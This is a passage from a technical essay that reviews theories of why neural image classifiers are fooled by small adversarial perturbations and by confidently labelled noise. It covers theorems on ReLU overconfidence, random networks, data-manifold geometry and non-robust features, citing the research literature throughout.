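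Krotov and Hopfield also ran the most direct test of the linear account by replacing the ReLUs in ordinary networks with higher powers and changing nothing else. These networks resisted adversarial examples better than ReLU networks but less well than the memory networks, so some of the memory networks' benefit must come from the rest of their design. The switch from shared fragments to whole-digit prototypes is a plausible source, since a network that compares an image with prototypes has learned something about what a digit looks like as well as what separates one digit from another.

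## What do the theorems about ReLU networks show?

ReLU networks are nonlinear, so the algebra of the linear model does not apply to them directly. But researchers have proved similar results for ReLU networks, both for inputs far from the data and for tiny changes to an input. A theorem about inputs far from the data holds for almost any weights, while most of the theorems about tiny changes assume that the weights are random.

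### Why every ray ends in one linear piece

The linear pieces of a ReLU network come from its units, each of which is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. For a fixed pattern of units on and off, each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the network is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Each hidden unit then switches on or off at a flat boundary in the space of inputs, so the inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides that may extend to infinity. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many polytopes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that convolutions, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

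Suppose we multiply every pixel value of an input x by a factor α. As α grows from zero, the point αx moves along a ray that starts at the origin, the all-black image. Each polytope is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a polytope can never return to it. Since there are finitely many polytopes, the ray eventually stays in one of them.

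### Scaling an input drives confidence to 1

In that last polytope, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where the slope v_k holds one weight per pixel value and a_k is a constant. Let m be the class with the largest v·x. Its probability is

p = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp(α(v_k − v_m)·x + a_k − a_m))

Every (v_k − v_m)·x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, and the confidence approaches 1. The proof fails only if two classes tie for the largest v·x. If no two classes share the same slope in any polytope, such ties occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, so the theorem covers "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition.

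A network with two classes, A and B, and two hidden units illustrates the process. Suppose that along some ray the units' outputs are max(0, 2α − 1) and max(0, 3 − α), and that A's logit minus B's is half the first output minus the second. At α = 1 this gap is −1.5, so the network predicts B with 82% confidence. The second unit switches off at α = 3, and from there on the gap is α − 0.5, so doubling α roughly doubles it. The network predicts A with 98.9% confidence at α = 5 and 99.99% at α = 10. The final label depends on the logits' slopes in the last polytope the ray enters, and it need not match the label at the start.

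If both units had switched off as the input moved farther away, the gap would have stayed constant. This does happen in practice. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) added ever larger multiples of random noise to photographs from other classes and tracked the confidence of several CIFAR-10 classifiers. Most of the models approached full confidence, including some that had started with low confidence on these photographs. A model called GOOD, whose training limits its confidence around unrelated images, did not. In every distant region they examined, all the units in its last hidden layer were off, so its logits no longer changed, but this isn't guaranteed to happen in every direction.

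Hein and colleagues also proved the opposite result for RBF networks. Let r be the distance from an input to the nearest stored point, γ the rate at which the units' responses fade, and A the largest total difference between two classes' output weights. The gap between any two logits is then at most A·exp(−γr²). Every one of the K class probabilities lies within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

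With ten classes, A = 100 and γ = 1, every class probability is within one percentage point of 10% at a distance of 2.64 from the nearest stored point, and within 0.1 percentage points at 3.04. The theorem gives no protection close to the stored points, where Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network mislabelled more than half of its FGSM images.

### Images live in a bounded box

The ReLU theorem requires multiplying an input by a factor α that grows without limit, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 1. A noise image with 3,072 values drawn uniformly from that range almost always has one above 0.99, which scaling pushes past 1 before α reaches 1.01. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

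They measured how far out high confidence appears by scaling uniform noise until ordinary networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise to the box by setting every value above 1 to 1. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the dataset, still received more than 95% confidence. These are valid fooling images, but the theorem does not explain them because clipping moves them off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to 1.

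Many other departures from the training data lower confidence instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the constants in those layers dominated the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network shows both tendencies. Its mean confidence was 94.9% on test images and 82.5% on smoothed noise, but 100% after a search had changed each value of the noise by up to 0.3. Inside the box, then, distance from the data predicts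 confidence poorly, and the direction of the change matters a great deal.

### Training cannot remove the effect, but architecture can

The proof does not depend on how a network's weights were set. Adversarial training changes the slopes and constants, but the network is still a ReLU network, so on an unbounded domain its confidence also approaches 1 as α grows, unless classes tie. If the slopes are gentler, α has to be larger. Even ACET, which Hein and colleagues designed to lower confidence around noise, raised the median α on CIFAR-10 only from 8.1 to 45.3. On MNIST the median rose to 3 × 10^15, which is consistent with the theorem but scales inputs far outside the range of any image.

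Changing the network's architecture can remove the effect. Meinke and colleagues combined a classifier with a second ReLU network that estimates the probability q that an input belongs to the task. The final probability of each class is q times the classifier's probability plus (1 − q)/K. The second network's output weights are all negative, and the units that feed them are never negative. Far out along a ray, these units still grow linearly, but their growth pushes q towards zero, so the confidence falls towards 1/K. The guarantee requires at least one of these units to keep growing along the ray, which held in every case they checked.

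Layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, also limits growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected outputs of infinitely wide networks bounded everywhere after training with squared error. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. A bounded output can still be large enough for near-certainty, so this result does not rule out fooling images. Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights, also have only partial protection. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) reports that the confidence of a simple two-class version converges to a constant below 1 that may still be well above one half.

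Using a smooth activation function is not enough to prevent divergence either. The theorem does not cover GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that the output of a GELU network also diverged on both sides of its training data.

### Small changes flip random networks

The theorems on small perturbations start with untrained networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) considered fully connected ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights and one output, whose sign determines which of two classes the network predicts. An untrained network has no correct labels, so the theorems concern perturbations that change the output's sign rather than adversarial examples in the strict sense.

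The linear case explains the distance. Let x have d values and norm √d, and let w be a random list of weights with norm close to 1. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the score w·x is typically about 1, compared with √d if w and x were parallel. Moving x a distance of about 1 along w is therefore enough to reverse the score's sign. That distance is about 1/√d of the norm of x, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet image.

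Daniely and Schacham proved that the same holds, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. With x scaled as above, the output is at most about √(log d). The gradient's norm stays above a positive constant throughout a ball around x, because moving within the ball can switch off only a few of the clearly active units. Following the gradient for a distance proportional to √(log d) therefore reverses the output's sign. This works for any fixed nonzero input with probability approaching 1 as d grows, so the vulnerability comes from the network rather than from the distribution of images.

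Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers narrow. They showed that the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around x, so the network is close to linear there and a single step suffices. Goodfellow and colleagues had suspected this behaviour in trained networks.

Later proofs rely less on ReLU. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, allowed any width and a broad class of units, and needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient's direction. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the result to convolutional networks. For sigmoid-like units, only the first layer has to be random, and any layered network may follow it. Daniely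 and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that for typical inputs, one gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d, essentially the shortest distance possible, reverses the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 95%. Their proof requires smooth units, so it excludes ReLU, for which they only conjecture the same result.

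There is less evidence that these results hold after training. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling each image to a norm of 28. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent changed the label by moving the image only a few units. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it allows at most √d training examples, or 388 for ImageNet images. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves near-linearity, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements on trained networks suggest that it often does not.

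### One premise, two consequences

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying an input x by a positive α multiplies the score f(x) by α, and the score equals ∇f(x)·x, where ∇f is the input gradient. The scaling property alone makes confidence approach 1 as any input with a nonzero score is scaled up, even if the input has only two dimensions. For a small change to the input to reverse the score's sign, the gradient must also be large compared with the score and stay roughly constant until the score reaches zero. Random weights in high dimensions meet both conditions.

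The two effects depend on the score in opposite ways. If the score is s and the gradient has norm g, the nearest change of sign is about s/g away, while reaching a high score S requires scaling the input by S/s. For a given gradient, a larger score therefore makes the label harder to flip but reduces the scaling needed to reach near-certainty.

Random networks can also have either property without the other. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a wide random ReLU network with at least d³ layers is almost constant over all inputs of a given norm. The network gives every input a score of the same sign, so no small change can reverse it. The score still doubles whenever the input doubles, so confidence approaches 1 as any input is scaled up. The example matters only in principle, because CIFAR-10 images would require at least 29 billion layers.

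The reverse case can occur in a network with only two layers. Montanari and Wu's theorem covers random networks with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. A change of order ‖x‖/√d, or slightly more, is enough to reverse the sign of the score, but scaling the input without limit only pushes each unit's output toward −1 or 1. With their random output weights, the final score then has a standard deviation of 1, and a score of 1 corresponds to 73% confidence. Small changes can therefore flip a label without piecewise linearity, and the very deep ReLU network shows that piecewise linearity does not guarantee such flips.

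For images with valid pixel values, a large gradient that keeps roughly the same direction is a better candidate for a shared cause than unlimited growth of the score along a ray. In the random linear classifier, a change of length 1 can flip the label of a typical input. With the same weights, changing a mid-grey image of CIFAR-10 size within the valid pixel range can shift its score by about 22, which is enough for near-certainty. In a deep network, the gradient would have to keep roughly the same direction over a much longer path to produce the fooling image than to flip the label, and the random-network theorems guarantee a stable direction only close to the starting point.

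## Do both failures come from leaving the data manifold?

The theorems about random networks hold for almost any input, so they don't depend on where photographs lie in the space of images. A second explanation of the two failures starts from the fact that photographs fill only a tiny part of that space. Training shapes a network's output in that part, and elsewhere the output can be almost anything. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples and fooling images both come from outside the part where training shaped the output.

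### The manifold hypothesis

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, while a random list of 3,072 pixel values looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural images lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The Earth's surface, for example, is a manifold in three-dimensional space, but two numbers, latitude and longitude, fix a position on it. The codimension is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus the number of dimensions of the manifold. It is one for the Earth's surface and probably thousands for photographs.

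Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10's image space account for 95% of the variance. For MNIST, 153 of 784 do. These directions span a flat space, and a curved surface inside it can have fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate 10 to 20 dimensions for the photographs in a single CIFAR-10 class. But images also vary in the remaining directions, which account for the other 5% of the variance, so the manifold of real photographs has no sharp boundary.

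A linear classifier shows why training has no effect in directions where the data do not vary. Each training step adds multiples of training images to the weights. If every image has the value zero in some direction, the weight in that direction keeps its random starting value. Test photographs don't reveal this weight either, because they also have the value zero in that direction.

### A perfect boundary that passes close to every point

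Tanay and Griffin call the resulting problem boundary tilting, which a two-dimensional example can show. Suppose an image consists of two values, a and b. The value a lies between −3 and −1 in class A and between 1 and 3 in class B. In both classes, b stays within 0.01 of zero, so the data lie almost on a line.

One classifier uses a as its score, so its boundary is at a = 0 and every point is at least 1 away from it. Another uses a + 50b. Since 50b is never larger than 0.5 on real data, every member of B scores at least 0.5 and every member of A at most −0.5. This classifier also separates the classes perfectly, but its boundary makes an angle of only about 1° with the line of data. The distance from a point to the boundary is

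|a + 50b| / √(1 + 50²)

which is at most 0.07 for any point in either class. The point (2, 0) changes label when b falls by just over 0.04, although the nearest member of A is 3 away.

The tilt also produces confident labels far from the data. The point (0, 1) has an a value midway between the classes and a b value 100 times larger than any in the data. The first classifier gives it a score of 0, or 50% confidence, and the second gives it a score of 50, or nearly 100% confidence. Removing the weight on b would remove both failures, but it would not remove every fooling input. Both classifiers give (30, 0) a score of 30, even though that point is ten times farther out than any real one.

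Tilting the boundary has little effect on accuracy only if the data vary very little in the direction of the tilt. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for the share of points whose labels change. If the variance is 1 along the main direction and one millionth along the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of points. If the smaller variance is one hundredth, the same tilt changes 17%.

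Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilts to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines on handwritten threes and sevens with seven strengths of regularization, which here penalizes large weights. The angle between a machine's weights and the difference between the average three and the average seven was 4° with the strongest regularization and 83° with the weakest. The weakly regularized machines fitted the training digits almost perfectly, did worse on test digits, and had weights that looked like noise. This kind of overfitting cannot fully explain adversarial examples in deep networks, since they occur even in networks that classify new photographs very well.

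### Leftover weights in a trained network

Melamed and colleagues found a cause that does not require overfitting. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes, in which training adjusts only the hidden units' weights and all the data lie in a flat subspace. As in the linear classifier, the part of each unit's weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. They proved that at any point in the subspace, the perpendicular part of the input gradient almost certainly has a norm of at least

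√(kℓ / 2md)

where d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number perpendicular to the data, m the number of hidden units and k the number of those that are on. If half the units are on and the data fill 216 of 3,072 dimensions, the bound is 0.48. With pixel values of about 1 in size, an image has a norm of about 55. Training has little reason to push scores very high, because the loss is soon close to zero, so a move much shorter than 55 can cancel the score.

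Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a move exists and that the same direction works for many inputs. This second theorem requires far more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units, so with the CIFAR-10 figures above, it covers networks with at most eight hidden units. They also showed that starting from smaller weights, or penalizing large weights strongly enough, can make the network more robust in these directions, which is what we would expect if leftover weights are the cause.

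Their argument also applies to fooling images. If an input has no component in the data's subspace, each hidden unit's response depends only on the unit's initial weights, so the trained network gives the same output as it did before training. For random noise with a norm of 55, that output typically has a magnitude of about 0.7, or 67% confidence. For an input of the same norm in the direction of the adversarial perturbation, a narrow network's output is about 27, which is near-certainty. In this model, the weights that training leaves unchanged are enough to cause both failures, but finding inputs that get near-certain labels requires a search.

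### Unused dimensions are an opportunity, not a cause

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, treat curved manifolds as well as flat ones. To resist every perturbation of size ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube has as many dimensions as the whole image space, even if the manifold has few, and training points cover the tube poorly. One of the paper's datasets is two flat squares, each 20 units wide. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points are enough to cover the squares, but by the paper's formula they fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 when the squares lie in a 500-dimensional space.

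They also trained ordinary networks to tell apart two concentric circles in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles stayed the same and the training data sampled them densely, but the networks became steadily easier to attack as the dimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same attacked points almost perfectly. Moving a point perpendicular to the plane of the circles adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training point, so its nearest neighbour does not change.

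High codimension therefore harms only classifiers that respond to the unused directions. The nearest-neighbour classifier also shows that ignoring those directions would not prevent both failures. It labels static just as it labels a photograph, with nothing to indicate that the label is unreliable.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason that training would make networks respond to these directions. In their account, the class boundary first moves close to the whole manifold. It then bends into slight dimples, passing just below the photographs of one class and just above those of the other. The dimples can be shallow if the score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, and this makes them easier to learn than a boundary that cuts straight across the manifold. In a network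 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then stopped falling, as this account predicts.

In this account, "vast half-spaces of pseudo-images" lie on either side of the manifold, and the network labels them as cats or as guacamole although they look like neither. A small perturbation moves an image just inside one of these half-spaces. Shamir and colleagues discuss only adversarial examples, but a search for a fooling image could end deep inside the same half-space.

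### How perpendicular are adversarial perturbations?

Testing these ideas on photographs requires a model of the manifold, and nobody has an exact one. Shamir and colleagues approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Varying the code traces out a surface in the space of images. They measured how much of each adversarial perturbation lay along this surface, and also ran attacks restricted to it.

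| Dataset | Dimensions of the surface | Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-surface part | Same ratio for random noise | Distance needed on the surface ÷ distance with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

Attacks along the data manifold needed perturbations about four to six times as large as unrestricted attacks did, while attacks that avoided moving along it needed perturbations at most 3% larger. The perturbations along the manifold also made visual sense. For example, one turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring the plane and shortening its wings.

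These numbers support the dimpled manifold less than they seem to. Random noise is also almost perpendicular to the surface, because nearly all directions are. Adversarial perturbations were more perpendicular than noise only on CIFAR-10. The extra distance an attack needs when it stays on the surface also nearly equals the ratio in the third column, as it would for any linear score attacked along its gradient. Attacks that leave the surface may need less distance because there are so many off-surface directions, without the network being steeper in each of them.

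The surface is also a rough approximation. CIFAR-10 test photographs were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions. By that measure, the original photographs were off the manifold by about 26 times the length of a successful perturbation, which was about 0.3.

In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's measurements on the circles, the manifolds are known exactly, but a similar difficulty remains. In 501 dimensions, the most they tested, 93% of FGSM perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, but so are almost all random directions. In two dimensions, 88% were, compared with about 11% expected by chance. However, the perpendicular direction in two dimensions is also the direct route to the other circle, so the perturbation moves towards the other class as well as away from its own.

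### Errors on the manifold itself

If adversarial examples exist only because networks are untrained off the manifold, there should be none on it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known as *Adversarial Spheres*. Their two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so the manifold is known exactly. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones, but they still found adversarial examples on the spheres.

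They then attacked it with gradient steps, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so that its true class could not change. The attack still found errors, on average only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that rare errors must lie close to most points on a high-dimensional sphere, whatever the model. They estimate the greatest possible average distance to the nearest error as

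Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is about 0.10. A different model, with quadratic units and unlimited training data, learned a boundary with no errors at all and so had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the spheres as under-sampled. Each has 499 dimensions, so even 50 million points cover it very thinly. Only one direction leads off each sphere, whereas the manifold of photographs seems to have few dimensions and thousands of directions leading off it. For a sphere in 20 dimensions with a 1% error rate, the same estimate gives a distance of 0.52, five times as far as on these spheres.

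Gilmer and colleagues' own calculation for MNIST also limits how far the theorem extends. They constructed a set containing 1% of the digits whose average distance from a digit is 6.59. A classifier that was wrong only on that set would be hard to attack. Their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to its nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close, so most of the vulnerability must come from the network.

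Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. They built a synthetic dataset, FONTS, with a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates letters from 1,000 fonts. Because the program is differentiable, they could search its settings for the valid image closest to any input. For adversarial examples made in the usual way, that image was almost always the original letter, so the perturbation had led almost straight off the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image with the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

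To find errors on the manifold, they changed the program's settings instead of the pixels. For real images, they used a separate generative network for each class to turn a short code into a picture. A network for eights should produce only eights, so the true label should stay the same. These searches were much harder than ordinary attacks but still succeeded, for example by removing the tail of an 8.

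Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, but ordinary attacks on normally trained networks succeeded about as often as before. This is better evidence than the angles, because the same change affected the two kinds of error differently. On-manifold adversarial examples behave like ordinary mistakes that more data can correct. More training images of the usual kind do not correct the off-manifold errors, which is what one would expect if those images leave the off-manifold directions unconstrained.

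By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks on two approximations of the manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks. But success rates are hard to compare across the two kinds of attack, because a limit on changes to a latent code, such as the one Stutz and colleagues used, can let the pixels change much more than an ordinary pixel limit does.

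### Would a model of plausible images be harder to fool?

Fooling images lie off the manifold, since they don't look like any natural image of the classes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the confident labels to how discriminative models work. Such a model learns p(y | x), the probability of class y given image x, and divides the whole space of images among the classes. The region for lions has to contain the photographs of lions, but it may also contain a far larger volume that has none. A search can reach a point in that region far from every boundary, where confidence is high, without coming near a photograph. This explanation fits Salvatore and colleagues' estimate that a standard network's confidently labelled regions have about 3,060 dimensions.

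A generative model learns p(x, y), the joint probability of an image and a label, and from this it can compute p(x), which measures how plausible the image is, whatever its label. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that such models might be harder to fool, because a low p(x) would be a reason to discount a confident label. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to it.

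The benefit depends on actually using p(x). Suppose an image is a single number x, and two equally common classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −1 for class A and 1 for class B. A generative model that knows this exactly computes

p(B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

At x = 10, nine standard deviations from the centre of B, the density p(x) is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, but the model's confidence in B is 99.9999998%. The formula for this confidence is the same as for a linear classifier with a score of 2x. Even a perfect generative model can therefore label a fooling input with near certainty, and the only sign of a problem is the low p(x).

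A low p(x) is also an imperfect warning. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, p(x) is highest at the mean, but samples almost never fall near it. With 3,072 dimensions, the density at the mean is about e^1536 times the density at a typical sample. A detector that rejected only images with low p(x) would accept the mean image, which is where Nguyen and colleagues started their gradient ascent.

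Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative classifier on small-perturbation adversarial examples. They chose the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM) because its generative model produces the label without a separate classifier on top, and because they could compute its input gradient. It misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits and 97.5% after an FGSM step of size 0.25, which was more than their maxout network misclassified. Being generative is therefore not enough to prevent adversarial examples. However, the experiment does not test Nguyen and colleagues' prediction, because it involved no fooling images and did not use p(x) to reject inputs.

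Another generative classifier, Schott and colleagues' ABS model for MNIST, did better. It learns a separate distribution for each digit and chooses the digit whose distribution best accounts for the image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give its accuracy as 80% under L2 attacks but 8% under L-infinity attacks. A variant that first turns every pixel black or white had 39% accuracy under L2 attacks and 77% under L-infinity attacks. How a generative model represents each class evidently matters a lot, and even then the model may be robust under only one norm.

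### Where the errors are and why they are confident

Being off the manifold is not enough to cause either failure. Almost every small random change to a photograph moves it off the manifold, yet the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested performed well on images changed this way. In the example with two values, raising b moves a member of class B just as far from the data as lowering b does, but it increases the tilted classifier's confidence in the right label. The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for ImageNet was far from the data and all equally unlike a photograph, but it produced near-certain predictions for only a small share of the classes.

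The off-manifold account explains why a model can have good test accuracy and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and why training on more ordinary photographs does little to remove them. It covers most of the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find, but not the errors on the spheres. It can explain why a very small change is enough only if the model's score also changes steeply in the off-manifold direction, which leftover weights or overfitting can cause.

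Saying that fooling images lie off the data manifold mostly restates their definition. It explains why training does not penalize a confident label on static, but not why the network is confident, since an unconstrained network could just as well be uncertain there. In Melamed and colleagues' model, plain noise gets only about 67% confidence, and only an input that lines up with many weights gets near-certainty. The confidence comes from how the score grows in that direction, as in the linear account.

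The account also assumes that off-manifold directions carry no information about the class. If b were slightly higher on average in class B than in class A, putting weight on b could improve accuracy, and training could tilt the boundary for that reason.

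## Do both failures exploit non-robust features?

In the earlier example with two values, b carried no information about the class, so any weight on it was an accident of training. But photographs may also contain faint patterns that do predict the class. Training for accuracy will put weight on these patterns even if people cannot see them and a tiny change can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples arise from this reliance on faint patterns. If static can contain the same patterns, this might explain fooling images too.

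### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some positive ρ if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over real images and their labels. A useful feature tends to be high in one class and low in the other. It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst change δ that the perturbation budget allows:

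E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second condition for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can, on average, make it point to the wrong class.

A small change to the earlier example shows the effect. Suppose a and b are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. Their means are 1 and 0.01 in class B, and −1 and −0.01 in class A. Either value alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and the two together 92%. Each has a usefulness of 0.71. If each value can move by 0.04, the usefulness of a falls to 0.68 and that of b falls to −2.12, so b is a non-robust feature.

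The most accurate possible classifier for these data uses the score 2a + 200b. A typical member of B, at (1, 0.01), scores 4, which means 98% confidence in B. Lowering b by 0.04 changes the score to −4, or 98% confidence in A. This classifier has no leftover weights and has not overfitted. Making it ignore b would protect it from the attack but reduce its accuracy to 84%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse pairs of normal distributions in general and find that an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

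### Learning from images with wrong labels

To show that real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every useful feature should be non-robust. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and labeled the image as that class. To a person, the results look like barely altered photographs with the wrong labels. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

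They chose the targets either at random or by a fixed rule for each class. When the targets are random, the visible content of an image is almost useless for predicting its new label. Fixed targets give every image of one class the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify nearly every test photograph. The second dataset in the table, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

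| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks therefore learned something from the perturbations that works on clean photographs, even when the visible content indicated a different class.

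Two researchers have questioned what the networks learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy with random targets. That leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, and leakage is a less natural explanation for the fixed targets, where the original robust features predict the wrong label. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it still generalized to the original test set. Wallace treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. On this view, the wrong labels reveal how the first network divides up the space of images, and the new network copies that division. The copied division works on new photographs only because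 the original does, so Wallace's explanation is compatible with useful features in the perturbations. However, it makes the experiment weaker evidence that those features belong to the data and not to the network.

### What would a fooling image have to contain?

The definitions of useful and robustly useful features do not strictly cover fooling images. Usefulness is an average over real images, and robust usefulness is an average over real images with small changes, but static is not a real image or a slightly changed one. To extend the account to static, we have to assume that a network responds to a feature in the same way wherever it occurs. Static should then get a confident label if it contains enough of the features the network associates with that label, even if it contains none that a person would look for.

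Another of Ilyas and colleagues' procedures comes close to making such images to order. It starts from an unrelated image and adjusts the pixels until the values in the network's last hidden layer match those for a chosen photograph. For an ordinary network, the adjusted image still looks mostly like its starting point, yet networks trained on a set of such images classify real photographs well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran the procedure from random noise, and the results still looked like noise. Since the network computes its logits from the last hidden layer alone, a close match gives the noise almost the same label and confidence as the photograph. (With an adversarially trained network, the same search produces recognizable images.)

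The evolved patterns of Nguyen and colleagues also contain features of their classes, but of a different kind. The "baseball" has stitching, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. On MNIST, images labelled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. Separate runs often found quite different patterns for the same class. Within a run, however, closely related classes, such as three kinds of lizard, got similar patterns, which suggests that the labels don't depend only on arbitrary quirks of the network.

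However, a change of 8 brightness levels cannot erase red stitching on a white background. The stitching would still predict "baseball" after any small perturbation, so it is probably a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The image is a fooling image because it shows the stitching without a ball. Static, by contrast, has no parts that people can name, so its features are better candidates for being non-robust. Reliance on non-robust features could explain confident labels for static, but the patterns need a broader explanation, which is that networks identify a whole object from only a few of its features.

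### Training on perturbed noise

If perturbations carry class features, a network should be able to learn from them even when they aren't added to photographs. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with images of uniform noise. They chose a random target class for each image, used a trained network to perturb the image towards that class, and trained a new network on the results. This method resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' single gradient step from noise, so the new network learned from something close to fooling images.

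Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer, two classes, and training images that are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long enough training, such a network decides the class of an input z by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z)

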